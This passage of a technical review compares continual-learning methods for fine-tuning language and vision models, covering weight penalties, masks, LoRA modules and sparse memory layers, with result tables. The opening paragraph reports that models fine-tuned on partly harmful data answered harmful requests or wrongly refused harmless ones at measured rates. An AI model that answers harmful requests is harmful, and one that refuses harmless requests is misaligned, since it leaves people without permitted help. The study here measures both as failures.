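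The alternatives also have drawbacks. In further tests on mathematics data, Alssum and colleagues replaced some of the customer's examples with harmful ones. Learning without Forgetting protected the model when 10 per cent of the examples were harmful, but at 20 per cent the model answered 56 per cent of harmful requests. Dark Experience Replay kept that figure below 5 per cent even when 30 per cent of the examples were harmful. However, with 10 per cent harmful data, it made the model refuse 14 per cent of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3 per cent for Learning without Forgetting. The team had dropped Elastic Weight Consolidation before these tests and did not include it in later ones on two other language models.

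### Rankings in a comparison of language models

In *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with 11 baselines, including Elastic Weight Consolidation. They trained four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights on eight tasks in a row, with 1,000 examples per task. The tasks included science questions, meeting summaries, German text simplification and Python code. They also tested the final models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, to see how much of their earlier ability the models had kept.

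The table shows the published results averaged over the four models and three task orders. The final score is the mean over all eight tasks at the end of training.

| | Final score | Backward transfer | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training of all weights | 32.4 | −13.0 | 7.7 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 34.7 | −9.6 | 7.8 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 25.8 | −11.9 | 8.4 |
| Replay throughout training | 40.3 | −2.1 | 6.7 |
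| Plain LoRA | 46.0 | −5.7 | 42.7 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 52.0 | −0.7 | 58.3 |

Elastic Weight Consolidation ranked eighth of the 12 methods by average final score. It beat plain training in eight of the 12 combinations of model and task order, but by only 2.4 points on average, and it left GSM8K scores essentially unchanged. Results varied greatly with task order. On Llama3-8B, the penalty raised the final score by 17 points in one order and lowered it by 6 in another. Wang and colleagues give no measure of variation between repeated runs, so the 2.4-point average gain is weak evidence of a benefit.

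Plain LoRA, whose only defence against forgetting is its small number of trainable parameters, did much better than the penalty. However, the penalised runs trained every weight, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty's effect. The penalised models also still forgot a good deal, so a larger λ might have helped. Zheng and colleagues tested the penalty more directly by adding it to LoRA, and found a clear gain on images.

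The GSM8K scores depend on which abilities the penalty was protecting. The standard method computes Fisher scores from earlier tasks in the sequence, so it does not directly protect abilities from pretraining. Replaying those tasks nearly eliminated forgetting of them, but it did not preserve GSM8K ability either. Full training used a learning rate of 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate in the Gemma2 study, and still wiped out most mathematical ability. This suggests that a lower learning rate alone would not have been enough to protect Gemma2, though the models and data were different.

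Elastic Weight Consolidation outscored Learning without Forgetting in 11 of the 12 combinations, the reverse of the result with safety training. Alssum and colleagues used LoRA and only two tasks in sequence, while Wang and colleagues trained all the weights on eight tasks, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

Imanov (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*, reports that Elastic Weight Consolidation performed about as well as plain LoRA and much worse than replay on Llama 4 Scout, a model with 109 billion weights. This result is too unreliable to add to the evidence. It covers only one model and is reported without λ or a measure of variation. One version of the paper describes freezing attention layers and measuring gradients across six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, but this work requires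 access to the weights, which the developers of those two models do not release. That version also attributes the most forgetting to dissimilar tasks in one place and to similar tasks in another. Another version covers 20 models and has a different set of experiments.

### Synaptic Intelligence on a speech model

Synaptic Intelligence can start recording its scores when fine-tuning begins. Ahadzi, Singh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Continuous Learning for Children's ASR* with Whisper small, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI. Whisper is a transformer with one stack of layers that processes the audio and another that produces the text.

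The team wanted to keep improving the model on children's speech without storing old recordings, since privacy laws can require companies to delete them. They divided about 125 hours of speech from American schoolchildren into ten batches and trained the model on each in turn. About half the children in each batch were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier batches. The test recordings came from 91 other children.

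After the first batch, the model got 21.42 per cent of the words in the test recordings wrong. Plain fine-tuning on the remaining nine batches raised this to 22.27 per cent, whereas Elastic Weight Consolidation lowered it to 21.11 per cent and Synaptic Intelligence to about 21.30 per cent. The difference between the two penalties is too small to show which is better.

Plain fine-tuning caused little forgetting in this experiment, raising the error rate by less than one percentage point. Ahadzi and colleagues acknowledge that the batches were very similar, as all the children were in grades 3 to 5. The test also measured general accuracy on children's speech, not accuracy on particular earlier batches. The team did not check whether the model still recognized adult speech well, the pretrained ability that fine-tuning on children seems most likely to damage.

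The penalised models may also have almost stopped learning. With Elastic Weight Consolidation, the test error was 21.11 per cent after the fourth batch and stayed exactly there through the next six, which contained about 75 hours of speech. Either an overly strong penalty or a very low learning rate could cause this. The team tried only two penalty strengths, 0.1 and 0.01, but many learning rates, from 0.0000125 down to 10⁻¹⁰, and the lowest would hardly move the weights. The comparison is fair only if the penalised and unpenalised models used similar learning rates.

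The penalties did not always keep performance steady. In another version of the experiment, the team used development recordings to choose the best of the latest three models as training went on. With Elastic Weight Consolidation, the error rate on those recordings rose from 19.79 to 21.07 per cent at the fifth batch before recovering.

Ahadzi and colleagues recommend trying Synaptic Intelligence first because it is faster. The speed difference is plausible because their formula for the Fisher scores sums over every token the model could output, and Whisper has about 50,000 of them. Sampling a few outputs instead would remove most of Synaptic Intelligence's speed advantage.

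## Tests of masks and subnetworks on transformers

Supermasks in Superposition and Winning SubNetworks both start from random weights, but a large language model is useful because of its pretrained weights. Applying masks to transformers therefore means either giving up those weights or changing the method. Researchers have tried both, and the most detailed trials used models with 6 million to 307 million weights, far smaller than current language models.

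### Random transformers

In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) kept the random weights fixed and used edge-popup to learn masks for translation. Each model learned a single task, so the study did not test forgetting. To save memory, the models reused one random layer at every depth, with a different mask at each. This worked about as well as giving every layer its own random weights.

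The scores below are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The masks kept half the weights. The trained transformers had 39 million weights for the first task and 86 million for the second.

| BLEU | German to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Trained transformer | 34.66 | 27.51 |
| Masks, all weights random | 29.45 | 17.29 |
| Masks, trained embeddings | 30.95 | 20.35 |
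| Masks, trained embeddings, layers twice as wide | 34.14 | 25.24 |

With all weights random, the masks reached 85 per cent of the trained model's score on the first task but only 63 per cent on the second, which had far more training data, at 4.5 million sentences. Doubling the width closed most of the gap. But the wider models took their embeddings from models already trained to translate between the same languages, so some of the task's knowledge was in trained weights. A program learning a sequence of tasks this way would have to share one set of embeddings across them or store a new set for each.

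### Pretrained language models

In *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) masked pretrained weights instead of finetuning them, as Piggyback does for images. They used BERT, which has about 110 million weights, and two related models, RoBERTa and the smaller DistilBERT. They left the embeddings and lowest layers unmasked. Each weight in the other layers they masked gets a trainable number, and the mask keeps the weight if that number is above a threshold.

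The team compared masks with ordinary fine-tuning on 11 tasks, including labelling parts of speech, classifying news and judging whether one sentence follows from another. BERT averaged 86.3 across the tasks with either method. DistilBERT averaged 83.7 with masks and 83.9 with fine-tuning, and RoBERTa averaged 87.2 with masks and 88.7 with fine-tuning. More than half of RoBERTa's gap came from the task with the fewest training examples, about 2,500.

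The masks on pretrained transformers worked best when they initially switched off only 3 to 10 per cent of the weights, whereas the transformers with random weights did best with half switched off. Pretrained weights already work together, so removing many of them destroys much of what the model has learned.

Zhao and colleagues trained each task separately and did not present the study as a test of continual learning. But the pretrained weights never changed and no mask depended on another, so learning the 11 tasks in sequence would have produced the same models, with no forgetting as long as the task identity was given. One copy of BERT takes 438 megabytes, and each extra mask adds about 9 megabytes.

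### Text tasks in sequence

In *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning*, Yadav and Bansal (2022) trained on text tasks in sequence. Their method, ExSSNeT, is close to Winning SubNetworks but learns in two stages. It first finds a mask over the current weights, then trains only those weights in the mask that no earlier task has used.

Supermasks and ExSSNeT operated only on a small convolutional classifier with random initial weights, not on the transformer itself. A frozen BERT turned the text into vectors for the classifier. Both methods received the task identity, and neither showed any forgetting.

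The comparison also included adapters, small trainable layers inserted into a pretrained model. The first set of tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The second set consisted of reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and online questions, and its results were averaged over four task orders.

| Average accuracy (%) | GLUE, 5 tasks | Web text, 5 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter, plain training | 24.7 | 19.6 |
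| One shared adapter with replay | 76.8 | 74.2 |
| A separate adapter for each task | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| Supermasks | 78.3 | 76.0 |
| ExSSNeT | 80.5 | 76.9 |
| A separate model for each task | 87.7 | 79.5 |

ExSSNeT's lead over separate adapters is negligible on the web text and uncertain on GLUE, where the adapters scored higher on the validation data, with 83.6 per cent to ExSSNeT's 80.1.

Most of the accuracy came from BERT. In a smaller test, Yadav and Bansal replaced it with GloVe, an older set of fixed word representations. Accuracy fell from 74.0 to 55.5 per cent for supermasks and from 74.8 to 62.8 per cent for ExSSNeT. Training the weights therefore added about 7 points with GloVe but less than one point with BERT. The experiment shows that masks can protect a small classifier on top of a language model, but it didn't test whether they can adapt the language model itself.

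### Soft masks in continued pretraining

In *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested masks inside the transformer. They trained RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million weights, on six collections of text in turn, three of customer reviews and three of academic papers. They then fine-tuned the model on a classification task from each field.

One of their baselines was HAT, which learns a nearly binary mask over units for each task and protects the units that earlier tasks use. The team's own method, DAS, gives each unit an importance score between 0 and 1 and changes only the training step:

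gradient ← (1 − importance) × gradient

Winning SubNetworks uses the same rule, but its mask values can only be zero or one. DAS also keeps the whole network active, so every task can use all the knowledge stored in it, and it needs no task label afterwards.

| | Average accuracy (%) | Forgetting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa without further pretraining | 79.3 | – |
| Plain continued pretraining | 80.8 | 1.05 |
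| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 79.7 | −0.01 |
| HAT | 75.7 | −0.29 |
| HAT inside adapters | 79.8 | −0.18 |
| DAS | 81.9 | −0.60 |

HAT showed no forgetting, but it was less accurate than the model with no further pretraining. Ke and colleagues argue that each subnetwork keeps the final task from using general knowledge stored in the rest of the model. This is the clearest evidence that separate subnetworks can harm a pretrained language model, although HAT, unlike Winning SubNetworks, masks units rather than weights. The result conflicts with the good scores that Zhao and colleagues got from masks. Their masks kept nearly all the weights and were trained directly on the final task, whereas HAT's masks were learned during pretraining on each field's text.

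DAS needs to score how important each unit is to RoBERTa's general knowledge, but the team lacked the model's original pretraining data. Instead, they passed the same text through the model twice, with different units randomly switched off each time, and measured how much the outputs differed. A unit scored highly if changing it would strongly affect that difference. Using scores from Wikipedia text and the usual word-prediction loss instead gave a final accuracy of 80.9 per cent, one point lower than with the two-pass scores.

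The soft masks account for only part of the gain. DAS also has a second loss that encourages the model to learn features that complement its old ones. Without that loss, accuracy was 80.9 per cent, almost the same as with plain training, though the model still did not forget. With a version of the loss but no masks, accuracy was 81.5 per cent. The model lost only about one point to forgetting under plain training, so there was little for any method to prevent.

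### Soft-TransFormers

*Soft-TransFormers for Continual Learning* (Kang and Yoo, 2024) extended Winning SubNetworks to pretrained vision transformers. Kang and colleagues had earlier softened the masks by giving low-ranked weights random mask values between 0 and 1. Soft-TransFormers learns every mask value, without scoring weights or applying a cut-off. All mask values start at 1, so training begins from the pretrained model, whose weights stay frozen.

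In the main tests, the masks covered the attention matrices in the last three layers of a 12-layer model with 86 million weights, and each task's mask held about 7 million numbers. Multiplying a nonzero weight by a freely chosen number can produce any value, so these masks can reach almost any solution that fine-tuning the same matrices could. In effect, the method stores a separately fine-tuned copy of those matrices for each task, which takes more space than a binary mask would.

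The mask still affects training, because large pretrained weights change most and those near zero hardly move. Under plain gradient descent, a weight's step is proportional to the square of its pretrained value, so a weight of 0.5 moves 100 times as far as a weight of 0.05 with the same gradient. The experiments used Adam, which would reduce that ratio to roughly 10.

Kang and Yoo added the masks to existing methods that learn prompts, extra inputs that steer a frozen model. The tests were class-incremental, so the program had to choose a mask for each image. DualPrompt chooses the task whose stored key best matches the image's features, and HiDe-Prompt uses a trained classifier.

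| Final accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualPrompt | 86.50 | 82.98 | 68.13 |
| DualPrompt with LoRA | 82.00 | 92.14 | 43.51 |
| DualPrompt with soft masks | 92.35 | 97.40 | 76.62 |
| HiDe-Prompt | 94.57 | 94.66 | 75.08 |
| HiDe-Prompt with soft masks | 98.39 | 98.88 | 86.93 |

The highest figures are hard to accept as class-incremental results. Zheng and colleagues reached only 92.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 when they trained a similar model on all the classes at once. Kang and Yoo reply that joint training uses one set of weights for every class, while separate masks can specialise. But HiDe-Prompt's classifier identified the right task for only 81 per cent of the images. To reach 98.4 per cent overall, the model must have classified at least 91 per cent of the remaining images correctly with the wrong mask.

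They attribute this to the masks staying close to 1, so that even the wrong mask leaves a good general model. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because masks so similar that the choice hardly matters should not specialise much either. Accuracy with NoRGa, a third prompt method, also rose from 98.4 per cent with ten tasks to 99.5 per cent with 50, although the model always had to choose among the same 100 classes. Splitting the classes into more tasks makes the problem easier only when the task is known. Task information leaking into the test would produce this pattern, but the published procedure includes no such information.

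In another of their experiments, which looks more like earlier results with masks, choosing the wrong mask lowered accuracy substantially. Using CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, they reached 96.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 when the program was told the task. Accuracy fell to 85.9 per cent when the program chose the mask by the gradient of the entropy, as Supermasks in Superposition does, and to 72.3 per cent when it chose by matching keys.

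The team also tested four model sizes on ImageNet-R. Accuracy with DualPrompt and soft masks rose from 49.3 per cent at 5.7 million weights to 78.9 per cent at 307 million. They did not report results for DualPrompt alone at each size, so the increase may come from better pretrained models rather than better masks.

### Masks in recent language-model research

Later work on language models mostly applies masks to small added modules or to the updates. Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, add a shared pool of modules to the attention layers and learn binary masks over the modules' weights for each task. At test time, the program selects the task whose stored key best matches the input. The method does not freeze weights that earlier tasks used, so it lacks the guarantee that Winning SubNetworks provides. The team still reports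 less forgetting than competing methods on two collections of language tasks, TRACE and SuperNI.

In *FGGM*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to diagonal Fisher scores to create a mask that determines which weights training may update, while the whole model stays active. They report that on TRACE, the model kept 9.6 per cent more of its general abilities, in relative terms, than after plain fine-tuning, and scored 4.4 per cent higher on the TRACE tasks than MIGU, a method that selects weights by magnitude.

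Comparisons like these need a random mask as a control, because updating fewer weights may reduce forgetting regardless of which weights are updated. *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting* (2026) includes this control for LoRA. It selects the LoRA entries with the largest average gradients, trains only those on every task, and compares the result with training an equal number of randomly chosen entries. Training the random entries caused less forgetting. *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a finer division, in which each training example updates only the subnetwork assigned to it.

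None of these trials applied Supermasks in Superposition or Winning SubNetworks in its original form to a language model with billions of weights. Kang and colleagues write that both "often underperform" on transformers, but they cite no test of this, so the methods may be untested at that scale rather than unsuccessful. The smaller studies suggest that masks over random weights would be a poor choice for a language model, and that masks over pretrained weights are more promising when the task is known.

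### A separate module for each task

Training one LoRA module per task keeps each task's parameters separate without requiring a mask over every weight. Training on later tasks cannot change a stored module, but the user or the system must still choose the right one at test time.

Yadav and Bansal found that separate adapters were far more accurate than a single adapter trained on the tasks in turn, although replay recovered most of the difference.

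Evidence on LoRA itself is less clear. In Kang and Yoo's tests, adding task-specific LoRA modules to DualPrompt raised accuracy by 9 points on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks but lowered it by 25 points on ImageNet-R. The stored modules could not have changed, so these uneven results suggest a problem with training or with choosing the module. CL-LoRA, which also uses task-specific modules, beat EWC-LoRA on only one of four datasets. All of these tests used images, so they do not show how well a large language model would choose among many LoRA modules.

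Separate modules also accumulate with every task, as Kang and colleagues point out, and complete separation stops related tasks from helping one another.

In *CRAFT*, Hossen, Siddika and colleagues (2026) try to avoid these costs by sharing modules between similar tasks. They freeze the language model's weights and learn low-rank changes to its internal activity. Within a shared module, a KL penalty keeps the outputs close to what they were before the new task. Each task also has a small private module in the deepest layers, and later tasks cannot overwrite it. The program infers the task from the learned changes. The team reports higher performance and less forgetting than with strong LoRA-based methods.

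### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, keep pieces of knowledge separate, rather than tasks. They built a language model of about 1.3 billion weights in which a memory layer replaces one of the 22 feed-forward parts. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value, which is a list of 1,024 numbers. For each token, the layer compares a query with the keys, picks the 32 best matches for each of its four heads, and outputs a weighted average of the matching slots' values.

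Any one token therefore uses a tiny part of the memory. However, some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing them would damage the model's other abilities. The method looks for slots that the new text uses heavily but ordinary text rarely uses. It borrows a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

score = (slot's share of all accesses in the batch) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

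N is the number of batches in a background sample of general web text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 2 per cent of the new text's accesses and appears in 900 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1001/901), or about 0.002. Another slot receives 0.5 per cent of the accesses but appears in nine background batches, so its score is about 0.023. The second slot ranks higher because so few background batches use it, even though the new text uses it a quarter as often as the first.

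At each step, training updates only the values in the t highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else. The selection changes with every batch, so the method needs no task boundaries, and the model selects the relevant slots at test time without a task label. But a later batch can overwrite a slot that an earlier one used, so the method, unlike a stored mask, is not guaranteed to prevent forgetting.

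In the main test, the model learned 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA, one at a time. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single fact, and each training step updated 500 slots. The team then measured forgetting on NaturalQuestions, a different set of factual questions.

| | Fall in NaturalQuestions score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89 |
| LoRA | 71 |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11 |

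These falls are relative. The sparse method learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two. In a second test, each method trained the model on 1,824 passages from Wikipedia, and the sparse method updated 10,000 slots per step. All three methods learned about equally well, but full fine-tuning and LoRA again caused more forgetting.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the memory model had a different architecture and a better starting score, and it was trained with plain gradient descent while the others used AdamW, a version of Adam. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW. Full fine-tuning and LoRA forgot less with plain gradient descent than with AdamW, but they also learned less.

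Tests within the memory model give stronger evidence that the choice of slots matters. Updating every slot the batch used, or ranking slots by use alone without the background sample, caused more forgetting without much more learning. Using the TriviaQA questions themselves as the background sample left general knowledge less protected. The method therefore has the same difficulty as Fisher scores, because both need text that represents what the model should keep.

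A fact seems to occupy few slots. Typically, all the paraphrases of a fact and the question about it shared 100 to 500 slots, and updating as few as 25 was sometimes enough for a correct answer. Skills such as programming may not separate into such small sets of slots, and Lin and colleagues tested only factual learning. They also did not compare the method with replay or a weight penalty.

Their model was pretrained with a memory layer from the start, unlike most published models. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) took an already trained model, the half-billion-weight Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and replaced three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers. They then trained the new layers on general instructions to repair the damage caused by the replacement. When the model later learned TriviaQA or another set of factual questions, updating selected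 memory slots preserved its other abilities better than full fine-tuning did. The measurements began after the repair, so they don't include whatever the model lost when its original layers were removed.

Goyal and colleagues also ranked slots by how much their use in the batch differed from their use in the background text, measured by each slot's contribution to the KL divergence. This ranking caused slightly more forgetting than TF-IDF on TriviaQA and less on the other question set. They did not test LoRA or replay, so the evidence for an advantage over LoRA comes from the model that Lin and colleagues built with memory from the start.
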